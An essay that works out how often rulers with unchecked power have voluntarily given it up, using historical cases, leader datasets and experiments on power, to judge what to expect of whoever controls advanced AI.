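# How often holders of unchecked power have given it up, and what that record says about those who control advanced AI

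## What it means to give up unchecked power

A few rulers have held great power and then given it up. According to Roman tradition, Cincinnatus, a farmer who became dictator in 458 BC to rescue a trapped army, won his war and went back to his farm about two weeks later. Sulla took Rome by force, made himself dictator, and resigned some years later to live as a private citizen. The emperor Diocletian abdicated in AD 305 and retired to a palace on the Adriatic coast. George Washington gave up his command of the American army in 1783 and declined a third term as president in 1796.

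A few people may come to control AI systems so capable that nobody else could check what they do with them. These four examples of rulers who gave up comparable power show that such people might give up theirs too. But anyone deciding how far to rely on that possibility needs to know how often it happens, which can't be worked out without also counting the rulers who held similar power and kept it.

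Unchecked power here means power that no court, legislature, army, party or public can currently force its holder to limit or surrender. In practice it is a matter of degree, since even the most absolute ruler needs guards who obey him.

### From examples to a rate

A base rate is the share of comparable cases in which an outcome occurred, and the point is to find it before looking at the details of the case at hand. If 200 rulers had held great power and ten of them had given it up, the base rate would be 10/200, or 5 percent.

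Now suppose that a well-read person can name eight of the ten rulers who gave up power, because giving up power makes a good story, but only twelve of the 190 who kept it. Eight of the 20 rulers she knows of gave up power, so she estimates the rate at 40 percent. The true rate is 5 percent, so her estimate is eight times too high even though everything she knows is true. Her error is selection bias, because a ruler's chance of entering her sample depends on the outcome she wants to estimate. That chance is 80 percent for rulers who gave up power and about 6 percent for those who kept it.

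Even if she remembered every case perfectly, she would still have to decide which rulers to count. The set of cases she treats as comparable is her reference class. Suppose half of the 200 had a party or a group of officers around them that could remove them, and eight of the ten who gave up power came from that half. The rate is then 8 percent for rulers whose colleagues could remove them and 2 percent for the rest. Both rates are correct, but only the 2 percent is much use for judging someone whom nobody can remove, and it rests on two cases.

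### Four tests for relinquishment

The numerator needs a rule as well. Relinquishment means giving up power, in fact and not only in title, when the holder could probably have kept it. A case has to pass four tests:

1. The person held the power, whatever his title.
2. He could probably have kept it.
3. He gave it up in fact, so that somebody else began to make the decisions.
4. He kept no indirect control over whoever made them.

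This definition has to be strict to support conclusions about AI. People who hope that the controllers of a powerful technology will one day hand power back gain nothing if those controllers change job titles but keep the power.

It can be hard to tell who held power, because a country's ruler may not hold its formal office. *Introducing Archigos*, by Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, presents a dataset of political leaders in 188 countries that identifies each state's "effective leader", meaning whoever exercised power in practice. Rafael Trujillo did not formally hold the presidency of the Dominican Republic between August 1938 and May 1942, but he ruled the country throughout, so a list of presidents would wrongly suggest that he had left power.

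The definition includes "probably" because we cannot observe whether a ruler who gave up power could have kept it. The evidence is always indirect, such as whether the army or the party had turned against him, whether there were crowds in the streets, whether he had just lost an election, and whether he was well enough to govern. The usual exit codes are too coarse to help much. In Archigos, a "regular" exit is any departure that follows a country's rules or conventions, and Goemans and colleagues give voluntary retirement, term limits and defeat in elections as examples. A president who is voted out therefore gets the same code as one who chooses to leave at the height of his power.

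*Codebook* (Chatterton, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025), the manual for a dataset of leaders since 1789, makes finer distinctions. It has separate codes for voluntary abdication or retirement, for term limits and election defeats, for a move to another office, and for retirement through ill health. These distinctions are closer to what is needed to count leaders who gave up power, but the code for voluntary retirement doesn't show whether a leader went on ruling from somewhere else.

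Exits forced by ill health deserve the separate code. According to The Moscow Times' *Will President Vladimir Putin ever relinquish power voluntarily?*, only failing health forced Fidel Castro to hand Cuba over to his brother Raúl. The article also describes António Salazar of Portugal, who lost power after a brain hemorrhage but went on believing he was the country's supreme leader. Nobody would say Salazar gave up power. Castro is a milder case of the same kind, yet a count of voluntary retirements discussed below includes him.

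Apparently clean departures most often fail because the leader keeps indirect control. Lee Kuan Yew stepped down as prime minister of Singapore in 1990 in favor of a successor he had chosen but, as The Moscow Times notes, kept a senior ministerial title for another 21 years. *In the Shadows of Great Men* (Jiang et al.) describes how he created the advisory post himself so that he could follow the new government's major decisions and intervene when necessary. Julius Nyerere left the presidency of Tanzania in 1985, but a network of officers personally loyal to him stayed on in the army and the security services and acted as a counterweight to his successor. Deng Xiaoping placed trusted proxies in high political and military offices in China and cultivated younger figures to succeed his own successor.

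Fear of the successor, as well as vanity, helps explain this pattern. A successor needs real authority to survive once the old ruler has gone, but that authority also makes him dangerous to the old ruler. He can promise to leave the old ruler's policies, family and friends alone, but nobody can hold him to the promise once he is in office. Jiang and co-authors see this as an important reason why many autocrats stay until they die, and why those who do leave try to constrain their successors first. They suggest that in some cases an aging leader may agree to go only because such constraints are in place. It seems to follow that rulers strong enough to have stayed will often be strong enough to keep control after leaving, so few cases will pass all four tests.

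A former ruler who keeps some influence should still count as having given up power, since every respected former leader has some. A workable test is whether the successor could overrule or dismiss the old ruler and survive doing so.

The definition does not ask about motive. Jiang and co-authors mention leaders who retire because a norm tells against lifelong tenure, because official duties exhaust them in old age, or because they want to set an example of orderly turnover. A tired ruler who could have stayed, and who really lets go, has relinquished power as fully as a high-minded one. (Where a norm binds him so tightly that colleagues would enforce it, he fails on another ground, because he could not have stayed.)

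Giving up unchecked power is different from restraint, which means staying within legal limits that one could break. A ruler can show restraint without leaving office. Someone who obeys the courts for thirty years when he could ignore them, and then dies in office, has shown restraint but has not given up power. Sulla came close to the reverse, killing his enemies in large numbers before he resigned.

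The other is a change of leader that leaves the regime as it was. When one general replaces another at the head of a military government, the first general loses power, but the ruling group keeps all of its own. How much a departing leader gives up depends on how much power he held personally. *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) defines personalist leaders as those who have concentrated power in their own hands instead of sharing it with a strong party committee, a royal family or a junta. If such a leader truly lets go, a great deal of power changes hands. A party secretary who retires on schedule may be giving up little power of his own.

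### Kazakhstan, Russia and Angola

In March 2019 Nursultan Nazarbayev unexpectedly resigned as president of Kazakhstan after 29 years in power. His chosen successor, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, then speaker of the upper house of parliament, became acting president and won a snap election that June with Nazarbayev's endorsement. No crowd or army forced Nazarbayev out, so at first glance he seems to have given up unchecked power voluntarily.

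But Nazarbayev had kept the chairmanship of the Security Council and continued to wield considerable power. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, whose data follow the de facto leader, treat him as the man in charge until January 2022. That month a rise in fuel prices set off large protests, and Tokayev used them to force Nazarbayev off the Security Council and arrest figures close to him, including the intelligence chief Karim Massimov. Neither departure counts as relinquishment, because Nazarbayev chose to step down in 2019 but kept real power, and he lost that power in 2022 only because he was forced out. A hasty coder could still record a success by combining his willingness in 2019 with his loss of power in 2022.

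Vladimir Putin left Russia's presidency in 2008 without giving up power. He had become president in 2000, when the constitution allowed two consecutive four-year terms. Dmitry Medvedev succeeded him in 2008 and Putin became prime minister, then returned to the presidency in 2012. Hot Air's *The new authoritarianism* (2020) calls this the "faithful-agent strategy", in which a president looks for a successor he can control so that he can keep governing while formally out of office. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz code Putin as Russia's leader in every year since Boris Yeltsin left, and they point out that the Archigos dataset does the same. A dataset that tracked only titles would record two lawful, peaceful departures, Putin's in 2008 and Medvedev's in 2012 after a single term. Neither was a surrender of power, because Putin kept his and Medvedev had little to give up.

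Sources disagree about whether José Eduardo dos Santos could have stayed in office when he left Angola's presidency in 2017 after 38 years. The *Dictator Demise Study* (2019), a list by the American Foreign Policy Council, a Washington think tank, of what became of 126 authoritarian rulers, puts him under voluntary retirement, with "No" in the column for whether anyone pushed him out. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz call his departure a forced resignation and cite it among cases in which splits within the elite were visible before a longtime ruler fell. Jiang and co-authors list Angola among the countries where the children of former presidents faced corruption investigations and lost powerful offices once their parents' influence had waned. This is evidence against dos Santos having kept lasting indirect control, but he could have lost control whether he left freely or under pressure. Gleditsch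 and Chiozza's *Archigos* dataset runs only to the end of 2015, so it doesn't cover his departure or the one in Kazakhstan.

### One list, several rates

The Council's list is useful because it is short enough to check row by row. It covers rulers of countries with at least 10 million people since the Second World War, or since 1950 according to the American Foreign Policy Council's web page on the study. But it also includes Hitler, Mussolini and the Greek dictator Ioannis Metaxas, who died in 1941. A ruler qualifies if he either came to power by means other than free and fair elections or ruled with total control. The list therefore includes some people who never held unchecked power, such as Surayud Chulanont, who headed an interim government in Thailand for two years.

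Fifteen of the 126 were still in power in 2019. Of the 111 who had left, 24 died of natural causes, 13 died violently in office, 55 were forced to retire and 19 retired voluntarily. So 17 percent of those who left did so voluntarily.

That figure depends on which rulers are counted. It falls to 15 percent if the fifteen sitting rulers are included, and rises to 26 percent (19 of 74) if the 37 who died in office are excluded. Excluding them because death settled the question is a mistake for most purposes, since it treats rulers who kept power until they died as if they never had the choice to give it up. Francisco Franco, for example, could have stepped down in any of his 39 years ruling Spain.

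The numerator, the count of leaders who gave up power voluntarily, is even less certain. The Council's researchers explain that they classed some leaders recorded as resigning around an election as voluntary retirements and others as forced, depending mainly on whether they read the act as "a genuine dismissal of power for a peaceful transfer" or thought the leader had no other choice. Whether the leader could have stayed is the right question, but the list answers it inconsistently. Hastings Banda of Malawi and Kenneth Kaunda of Zambia both gave way to demands for multiparty elections, stood, and lost, yet the list has Banda as forced and Kaunda as voluntary. Alejandro Lanusse and Reynaldo Bignone, both military rulers of Argentina, organized elections in the face of protest, but Lanusse is listed as forced and Bignone as voluntary.

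Treating Banda and Lanusse like their counterparts would raise the count to 21 of 111, or 19 percent, but applying the four tests lowers it by much more. The list's notes give reason to remove four of the nineteen: Kaunda, who lost to Frederick Chiluba; Bignone, who faced protests; Nazarbayev, who in the researchers' words "still retains significant influence and power"; and Daniel arap Moi of Kenya, whom the constitution barred from running in 2002. Moi's case is arguable, and he should be counted if he could have removed the bar and chose not to. Other sources give reason to remove dos Santos, who was under pressure, and Fidel Castro, who was ill.

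Deng Xiaoping also comes off the list. It records his rule as ending in 1987 with a voluntary retirement at 82, but Jiang and co-authors code him as China's de facto chief executive during the late 1980s because he was politically active, far senior to the party's general secretaries, and still chairman of its military commission.

Four more probably never held unchecked power. Hu Jintao retired in 2012 from a party whose senior figures had already shown that they could force a leader out. When Jiang Zemin wavered over stepping down in 2002, a coalition of party veterans with deep ties to the military fiercely opposed his staying on. Humberto Castelo Branco and Emílio Médici in Brazil, and Jorge Videla in Argentina, each passed the presidency to another general. According to the same list, a military coup removed Videla's successor, Roberto Viola, within nine months, and the next president,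 Leopoldo Galtieri, was removed after about a year, which suggests that Videla's own position was insecure.

| Coding decision | Cases taken out | Voluntary exits | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the Council coded them | none | 19 of 111 | 17.1% |
| The list's own notes undercut the label | Kaunda, Bignone, Nazarbayev, Moi | 15 of 111 | 13.5% |
| Other sources report pressure or illness | dos Santos, Fidel Castro | 13 of 111 | 11.7% |
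| He kept control after retiring | Deng | 12 of 111 | 10.8% |
| Colleagues could probably have removed him | Hu, Castelo Branco, Médici, Videla | 8 of 107 | 7.5% |

In the last row, the denominator shrinks along with the numerator. A ruler who could have stayed in office but left and kept control through others still counts as a failed case, while one who never held unchecked power should be excluded altogether. Consistency would also require excluding rulers whom colleagues removed, such as Viola, Galtieri and Nikita Khrushchev, and each of those exclusions raises the rate. If only 60 of the exits were by truly unchecked rulers and all eight remaining cases were among them, the rate would be 13 percent. A stricter definition therefore does not necessarily lower the rate. The effect depends on how many weak rulers are among those who gave up power and how many are among those who did not,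 which the list was not designed to show.

Some of the remaining eight cases are also doubtful. Surayud ran a caretaker government. Raúl Castro handed over the Cuban presidency in 2018 but stayed at the head of the Communist Party for another three years. Jerry Rawlings of Ghana left after two elected terms, which raises the same doubt as Moi's case. Olusegun Obasanjo is the most promising of the eight, because in 1979 he became the first Nigerian military head of state to transfer power peacefully to civilians. But his row gives his age on losing power as 70, which fits the end of his later, elected presidency rather than 1979. The list also lacks rows for Nyerere, Jiang Zemin and Ernesto Geisel, though it mentions Geisel as Médici's successor.

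A looser definition gives a higher figure. Jiang and co-authors recorded 472 changes of leader in autocracies between 1950 and 2019. In 207 of them the ruler died in office of any cause, and in 84 he was forced out and lived for at least another year. The remaining 181, about 38 percent, were what they call consensual exits by living rulers. That is more than double the Council's rate and about five times the strictest figure in the table. Some of the gap comes from the sample, which has no population threshold. Much of it must come from the word "consensual", which covers both a leader who retires because his party expects it and one who retires but can still give orders. Jiang and co-authors have no reason to exclude such leaders, since they set out to measure how far retired rulers still constrain their successors.

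## Why remembered examples mislead

Those rates come from lists that somebody checked row by row. Most people who wonder whether a powerful person might step down rely instead on a few names they remember, usually including Cincinnatus and Washington. Their sense of how unusual those men were is a poor guide to the base rate.

### Famous cases seem more common than they are

In 1973 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman described the availability heuristic, a shortcut in which people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. It works well when common things are also the easiest to recall, but it fails when something other than frequency, such as fame, makes a few examples easy to recall.

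To test this, Tversky and Kahneman played people recorded lists of 39 names, at one name every two seconds. Each list had 19 very famous people of one sex (such as Richard Nixon or Elizabeth Taylor) and 20 less famous people of the other. Some listeners wrote down the names they could remember, and they recalled an average of 12.3 of the 19 famous names and 8.4 of the 20 others. A separate group of 99 listeners only had to say whether the list contained more men or more women. Eighty of them wrongly picked the sex with the famous names, which had one fewer name on the list.

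These listeners had heard every name once, within the last minute or two. Someone thinking about rulers has heard of Cincinnatus many times and of most rulers never, so her error is likely to be larger. Trying harder may not fix it. When Tversky and Kahneman offered a dollar for the right answer to a related counting puzzle, 38 of 50 students still chose the wrong one. Tversky and Kahneman added that people can judge frequencies quite accurately when they watch a long run of events, such as colored lights going on and off, but nobody watches rulers come and go that way.

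The size of the error follows from a short formula. Suppose that a share p of rulers relinquish power, and that a person remembers each of them with probability m and each of the other rulers with probability u. Among the rulers she remembers, the share who relinquished power is:

pm / (pm + (1 − p)u)

Suppose 2 percent of rulers gave up power (p), and a reader remembers 50 percent of those who did (m) and 1 percent of those who did not (u). Out of 1,000 rulers, 20 gave up power, and she remembers ten of them. She also remembers about ten of the 980 who did not. So about half of the rulers she remembers gave up power, although only 2 percent of all rulers did. These numbers are illustrative, and I know of no measurement of m or u for rulers.

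Only the ratio of m to u matters. A person with a terrible memory would still get the right answer on average if she forgot both kinds of ruler equally often. In the names experiment the ratio was only about 1.5, which raised the famous share from 49 percent of the list to 59 percent of the names recalled. In the rulers example it is 50. The formula can also be used to calculate the true share from the remembered one. If half of the rulers a person remembers gave up power, the true share is 2 percent when the ratio is 50 and 9 percent when it is 10. Without some idea of the ratio, she can learn very little about the true share from her examples.

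### Studying only the rulers who left

Studying the known cases in depth to find out why these rulers gave up power avoids relying on memory, but it has a different problem. The cases were chosen because the rulers gave up power, which is the outcome the study is trying to explain. Political scientists call this selecting on the dependent variable.

Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, showed how studying successful cases can mislead scholars. Many believed that repressing labor helped developing countries grow. They had studied fast growers such as Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, and all five governments had kept workers under tight control. Geddes scored countries from 1, where unions were free and strikes fairly common, to 4, where unions were illegal or wholly controlled, strikes never happened, or violence against workers was severe.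 She then compared the scores with growth between 1960 and 1982.

Among the East Asian countries, differences in labor repression accounted for 56 percent of the variation in growth. Geddes then widened the sample to developing countries, leaving out communist states, rich oil exporters, very small countries and those with long civil wars. The figure fell to 7 percent, and the relationship was slightly negative. Slow-growing countries repressed their workers just as often, but researchers had overlooked them.

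The same thing could easily happen with rulers. Someone who looked only at Cincinnatus, Sulla, Diocletian and Washington, who had all commanded armies, might conclude that military success makes a ruler secure enough to leave. Caesar, Cromwell and Napoleon had also commanded armies, but Caesar ruled until his assassins killed him, Cromwell until he died, and Napoleon until foreign armies drove him out. Military success may still make leaving easier, but establishing that would require comparing successful generals who left with those who stayed.

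Geddes still finds studies of cases with a known outcome useful, because they show how the outcome came about and suggest causes worth testing. Whether a set of cases is biased also depends on the question. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in qualitative research, notes that misunderstandings about the dependent variable sometimes stall arguments about such bias. The 181 consensual exits that Jiang and co-authors counted would be a bad sample for studying why autocrats leave, since all of them left, but they are a reasonable one for studying how much control autocrats keep afterward.

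### Who wrote the record

Even a complete list depends on what people wrote about each ruler. Lustick (1996), in *History, Historiography, and Political Science*, pointed out that social scientists who test theories on history take their facts from historians, and had given almost no thought to how they choose those historians. Accounts of the same period differ in their facts and in their assumptions about what matters. A researcher who picks the most convincing account may therefore pick one that already reflects his theory, and then count it as evidence.

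For example, two sources disagree about whether dos Santos left office in Angola under pressure, so readers could cite whichever one supports what they already believe about why rulers give up power.

We have no accounts of Cincinnatus from near his time. The two fullest, by Livy and Dionysius of Halicarnassus, date from the late first century BC, more than 400 years after his dictatorship. Even Fabius Pictor, the first Roman to write a history of the city, worked around 200 BC, some 250 years after the dictatorship. Livy admitted that most of the early records had perished when the Gauls burned Rome around 390 BC.

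Livy was also open about his moral purpose. He wrote in his preface that history is useful because it gives readers examples to imitate and to avoid, and he introduced the story of Cincinnatus as a lesson for people who think that only the rich can achieve anything great. He was writing just after Augustus had won a long series of civil wars and taken control of Rome, when a story about a man who gave up supreme power after sixteen days and went home would have seemed very relevant.

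The popular version is simpler than Livy's. In Livy's account, Cincinnatus put off his resignation until a court had convicted the man whose testimony had sent his son into exile, and the tribunes were too frightened of the dictator to obstruct the trial. Livy also says that the office had a limit of six months, so Cincinnatus gave up at most five and a half months of lawful command. (Whether any Roman dictator of that period held unchecked power is a matter for the full count of dictators later on.)

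The story may still be true in outline, but it survived and took its present form largely because Cincinnatus resigned. A dictator who did his job and went home without giving later writers a moral might be only a name in a list. Writers like Livy raised m in the formula for one kind of ruler centuries before modern readers' own memories could affect it.

### Does the bias always favor restraint?

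So far the argument assumes that rulers who keep power are easy to forget. Many are not. Most people can name Nero, Stalin and Hitler, and plenty of them could not name Diocletian. If p stays at 2 percent and m at 50 percent, the result depends heavily on how memorable the other rulers are:

| Chance of remembering a ruler who kept power (u) | Share of remembered rulers who gave it up |
|---|---|
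| 1% | 51% |
| 5% | 17% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 80% | 1.3% |

If u is 50 percent, the bias disappears, and if u is higher, the bias reverses, so that giving up power looks rarer than it is. However, u is an average over every ruler who kept power, and most of them were far less notorious than Nero. Suppose a person remembers half of the most notorious tenth and 1 percent of the rest. Then u is 5.9 percent, and about 15 percent of the rulers she remembers gave up power. Remembering the famous tyrants reduces her error a good deal, but her estimate is still more than seven times the true rate.

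On the other hand, m may be lower than 50 percent. Abdel Rahman Swar al-Dahab took power in Sudan in a coup in 1985 and handed it to an elected government the next year, and few people outside Sudan have heard of him. If most rulers who gave up power were as obscure, the ratio of m to u could be quite small. I still guess that remembered examples make relinquishment look too common, but I don't know how large the error is. It will also differ from person to person, and someone who has just read a biography of Stalin may well make the opposite error.

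Most restraint leaves no trace. An officer who commands the garrison in the capital for five years and never marches on the palace gives historians nothing to write down. If two of 100 such officers staged coups, a list of coups would include those two and omit the 98 who held back.

Some of the 98 had no chance of staging a successful coup, and others may have planned one and lost their nerve, so they cannot all be credited with restraint. Few held unchecked power, since they had superiors, rivals and soldiers who might have disobeyed. The 98 are therefore a reason to think that officials obey the rules more often than history books suggest, but they do little to raise the estimate of how often people with unchecked power give it up.

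### The people who reach power

Listing every ruler and coding each one from good sources could correct all of these errors, but the list would still contain only people who became rulers. Geddes gives a military example. If every state that failed to adopt some sixteenth-century innovation had been conquered, every state in a random sample from the eighteenth century would have it, and the sample would not help determine whether the innovation mattered.

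Rulers go through a filter of this kind on their way up. Suppose that one in five ambitious politicians would be willing to give up unchecked power, and that reaching it means winning five contests in a row. Suppose also that the willing ones are half as likely as the others to get through each contest, because they compromise or walk away. Fewer than 1 percent of those who reach the top would then be willing to give up power. These numbers are also invented, but they illustrate how a disadvantage repeated at each stage can remove nearly everyone who would be willing.

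The filter can also favor restraint. In Livy's story the Romans sent for Cincinnatus, and Congress chose Washington to command its army. People who fear a tyrant will look for someone they trust to give up power afterward. This helps only when others grant the power, not when someone seizes it or builds it up gradually. People who can appoint a ruler may also be able to remove him.

Evidence on who seeks power is thin, and most of it concerns jobs with far less power than a ruler has. The economists Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang found that Indian students who cheated at a dice game were more likely than others to want government jobs. When Sebastian Barfort and colleagues ran a similar study in Denmark, where corruption is rare, the cheaters were less likely than others to want them. A plausible reading is that an office attracts dishonest people when it gives them a chance to steal, and unchecked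 power would presumably give them a greater one.

### What holding power does to people

A person who set out willing to hand over power may feel differently once she has it. Watching real leaders cannot show whether power changed them, because a corrupt leader may have been corrupt before he took office. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) avoided this problem by assigning power at random.

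In their first experiment, Bendahan and colleagues appointed 162 business students in Switzerland as leaders, each of whom decided how to divide money with anonymous followers in the same room. By default, a leader received 220 points and a follower 190. A leader with one follower could take 50 more points, in which case the follower lost 60. Some leaders had another option that gave them an extra 150 points while followers lost 180. Others had three followers instead of one, who split the loss. The researchers treated both the extra followers and the extra option as more power.

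Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues, in *Does power corrupt the mind?*, repeated this design in 2019 and analyzed the choices of 149 leaders. The table shows how often leaders in each experiment enriched themselves at their followers' expense. The 2015 figures are estimates from a statistical model, and the 2019 figures are simple shares.

| Leader's power | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
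|---|---|---|
| 1 follower, 3 options | 39% | 24% |
| 3 followers, 3 options | 61% | 26% |
| 1 follower, 4 options | 59% | 53% |
| 3 followers, 4 options | 78% | 47% |

The extra option made leaders more selfish both times, but the extra followers did so only in the original. Even the effect of the extra option lost statistical significance when Giurge and colleagues put back 14 leaders they had excluded because their sessions were too small to be anonymous. The researchers suggest that leaders may behave better when they can tell who their followers are.

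Calling the fourth option "power" is also misleading, because it was worth three times as much to the leader as the next most selfish choice. A student who turns down 50 points and accepts 150 has faced a larger temptation, and her character may not have changed. The distinction matters less for a ruler than it might seem, since unchecked power brings larger temptations with it, but it matters a great deal to anyone who hopes to solve the problem by finding a person of good character.

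The second experiment by Bendahan and colleagues comes closer to showing a change. Before anyone knew who would lead, the students said what a responsible leader ought to do, and about 3 percent chose the selfish option. The 168 leaders then each made 15 decisions. Partway through, 72 of them gained two more followers and, later, access to the most lucrative option. Among leaders who had rejected selfishness beforehand, 47 percent of those with little power never took a selfish option in the last ten decisions, compared with 19 percent of those who gained power.

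Leaders who scored high on a personality test for honesty made fewer selfish choices at first, but gaining power affected them no less than it affected others. Selfishness grew most among leaders who had both high power and high testosterone. *Testosterone increases narcissism and corruption among those with power, study suggests* (Dolan, 2018) describes later research that linked the hormone to a sense of entitlement and a willingness to exploit others. As in the first experiment, temptation explains part of the result. The chance that a newly powerful leader would choose selfishly in all five decisions of a stage rose from 20 to 25 percent when the followers arrived, which may have been luck. It then rose to 39 percent when the lucrative option became available.

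In a different game, Hoeft and Mill gave one member of a group the sole right to punish the others for contributing too little to a common fund. They varied how severe the punishment could be and how visible the contributions were, and in every version many punishers abused their position for personal gain.

But power does not always make people behave worse. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 results from 48 papers, covering 14,871 people who had been made to feel powerful or powerless for a short time. On average, feeling powerful had no significant effect on how helpful, generous or cooperative they were. The effect depended on whether other people could see them. In public, people who felt powerful behaved better than those who felt powerless by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, which is a large gap. In private, they behaved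 worse by about a third of a standard deviation, though that estimate narrowly misses significance. Some entries in the study's published data have the opposite sign to their confidence intervals, so I would not rely heavily on the exact figures.

Another possibility is that power strengthens the traits people already have. W. P. Carey School of Business' *Why power makes people bolder* (2026) reports this conclusion from a review of more than 400 studies. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology describes two experiments in which power increased cheating among people who had first been led to think well of cheating and reduced it among those led to think badly of it. If so, the process that filters who gains power matters even more, because the traits of those who get through will grow stronger. The honesty result in Bendahan and colleagues' experiment fits this view poorly, since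 power should have made honest leaders more honest and did not.

The dictator games are quite realistic in one respect. The followers could do nothing to stop or punish the leader, which is closer to unchecked power than most real offices are. In other respects the games are very different from ruling a country. The first experiment took about 15 minutes, and leaders went home with between $12 and $21. In the second they earned up to $98. None of them had fought for the position or spent decades surrounded by people who depended on their favor. Bendahan and colleagues note that their design leaves out how people gain and lose power.

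That omission is the most serious one for the question of whether people give up power. A ruler who steps down has to trust his successor with his safety, his family and his fortune, while a student who finishes the game collects her money and leaves. The student leaders also couldn't resign, so the game could show that a student lacked restraint if she took the extra 150 points, but not whether she would let someone else make the next decision.

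## How modern autocrats have left office

Unlike the students, real rulers can resign, and political scientists have recorded how thousands of them left office. Their datasets include obscure rulers as well as famous ones, which avoids the errors that come from relying on memory. But researchers built these datasets to study subjects such as coups, wars and sanctions, so nobody can look up the share of rulers who gave up power willingly.

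### What each dataset counts

The Archigos dataset covers the leaders of independent states since 1875. Goemans and colleagues recorded how each leader came to power and left it, and whether the leader faced exile, prison or death within a year of leaving. Their article used a version that ends in 2004.

| Manner of exit | Spells in office | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | 1,955 | 64.6% |
| Irregular | 577 | 19.1% |
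| Natural death | 184 | 6.1% |
| Still in office | 169 | 5.6% |
| Removal by another state | 72 | 2.4% |
| Retirement through ill health | 60 | 2.0% |
| Suicide | 5 | 0.2% |
| Unknown | 3 | 0.1% |
| Total | 3,025 | 100% |

Nearly two-thirds of these spells ended in a regular exit, but the figure is a poor guide to how autocrats leave office because the table mixes them with democratic leaders, who change far more often. Over 20 years, a country with a new prime minister every two years adds ten regular exits, while a dictator who rules the whole time adds one exit of any kind. Half of all leaders spent less than two years in office.

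The project's web page, *Archigos. A Data Base on Leaders 1875*, has a later version of the database and almost 900 pages of notes on individual cases. The notes are more useful than the codes for judging whether a particular ruler could have stayed in office.

The political scientist Milan Svolik built on Archigos but kept only the leaders of dictatorships between 1946 and 2008. According to *svolik_leader*, the documentation for a public copy of his data, 61 percent of the exits classed as regular or irregular were irregular (390 of 641). Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016) report a slightly higher figure, with about two-thirds of leadership changes in dictatorships breaking official rules or established conventions. That figure may also include changes in which only the successor's entry broke the rules. By either count, excluding democracies lowers the share of regular exits from about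 two-thirds to two-fifths or less.

Svolik also divided exits into 14 finer codes. Coups are the most common, with 202 cases, followed by sickness or death, with 86. Interim leaders are third, with 59. They took office for a stated period and left when it ended, but most were stand-ins after a death, a resignation or a coup, and few can have held unchecked power. Another code covers leaders who left by a collective decision, typically at the end of a term in a communist state or a junta. Their colleagues could probably have enforced that decision.

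Two codes come closer to describing a leader who gave up power. "Resignation" means that a leader left voluntarily, typically to retire, and "no contest" means that he could have run for another term but chose not to. The documentation gives counts only for the three most common codes, which don't include these two, so each can account for at most 59 of the 643 coded exits. Together they cover at most 118, or 18 percent. The true share is probably much lower, because 296 exits are divided among these two codes and nine others.

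A ruler can also leave while his regime stays in power. Geddes, Wright and Frantz's *New Data Set* therefore records regimes as well as the leaders within them. It defines a regime by the formal or informal rules that determine which group leaders come from and who influences policy. By this definition there were 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. Iran was autocratic for that whole period but had two regimes, the Shah's monarchy and the clerical state that replaced it in 1979. The clerical state stayed in power after its first supreme leader died.

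Iran's second regime survived a change of leader, which was the more common outcome. About 45 percent of leadership changes in autocracies brought down the regime, and fewer than a quarter led to democracy.

This dataset also gave much later work the label "personalist." To decide whether one man dominated a regime, coders answered factual questions, such as who controlled the security services and whether the dictator had killed or jailed other officers. Idi Amin of Uganda was a general, but Geddes and colleagues class his rule as personalist because he shut most of the army out of decisions. This method is closer to the idea of unchecked power than one based on whether the ruler was a military officer.

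They also recorded how each regime ended, counting coups, uprisings, insurgencies and invasions as coerced endings, and elections and rule changes by insiders as uncoerced ones. More than 80 percent of personalist regimes ended by coercion, compared with more than 60 percent of dominant-party regimes and fewer than half of military ones. Fewer than 20 percent of personalist regimes therefore ended without coercion, and some of those must have ended because the ruler held an election he expected to win and lost. These figures count the endings of regimes rather than the departures of leaders, so they exclude a dictator who dies in office and is succeeded by his son.

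Existing data described violent removals in detail but put lawful departures under the vague label "regular exit", which did not show why leaders left. *Introducing Regular Turnover Details, 1960–2015* (Licht 2022) adds how each of these leaders left and whether the successor was the outgoing leader's heir, a challenger or neither.

The appendix to her earlier study of economic sanctions, *Hazards or Hassles* (2014), shows how much those details matter. Of 672 exits that Archigos lists as regular, she classed 441, or 66 percent, as political failures. She counted a lawful exit as a failure if a challenger took over, or if the leader resigned under severe pressure, such as popular unrest or the threat of a coup. The sample includes democracies, so many of the 441 were ordinary election defeats.

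Licht classified exits by whether leaders had lost political support, not by whether they chose to go, so the 441 cannot be read as forced exits or the other 231 as voluntary ones. Bill Clinton's departure in 2001 counts as a failure because George W. Bush came from the other party. By the same rule, a general who holds a free election and hands the country to his opponents has failed, while one who hands it to his brother has not, even though the first has given up far more power.

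The appendix also lists 222 handovers to political heirs between 1970 and 2004, 20 of them under severe pressure. Roughly two dozen of the other 202 were resignations in countries usually classed as autocracies. These include the resignations of Léopold Senghor, who gave up the presidency of Senegal in 1980 after 20 years, and of Nyerere and Lee Kuan Yew, who both kept considerable influence. They also include that of Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr, who resigned as president of Iraq in 1979 in favor of Saddam Hussein. Historians generally think Saddam forced him out, but Licht relied on news accounts to detect pressure, and these may miss private threats.

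Chatterton and colleagues code voluntary retirement separately, so their data could eventually be used to answer the question more directly. But their February 2025 codebook contains definitions and no totals, so it does not yet provide a rate.

### Why 27 percent is a ceiling

Personalist leaders who have ruled for decades are probably the modern rulers closest to holding unchecked power. In their 2022 article, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz studied them to judge how Putin might leave office. They updated Svolik's exit data and the regime data to 2019, then examined the 181 leaders of the 123 authoritarian regimes in power at any time from 1992 onward. They left out monarchies. The table covers leaders who had ruled for at least 20 years.

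| Outcome | All leaders | Personalist leaders | Personalist leaders aged 65 or over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died in office | 31% | 40% | 50% |
| Fell to protest | 24% | 20% | not given |
| Fell to civil war | not given | 13% | not given |
| Fell to a coup | 10% | under 10% | not given |
| Democracy followed within a year | 24% | 20% | 8% |

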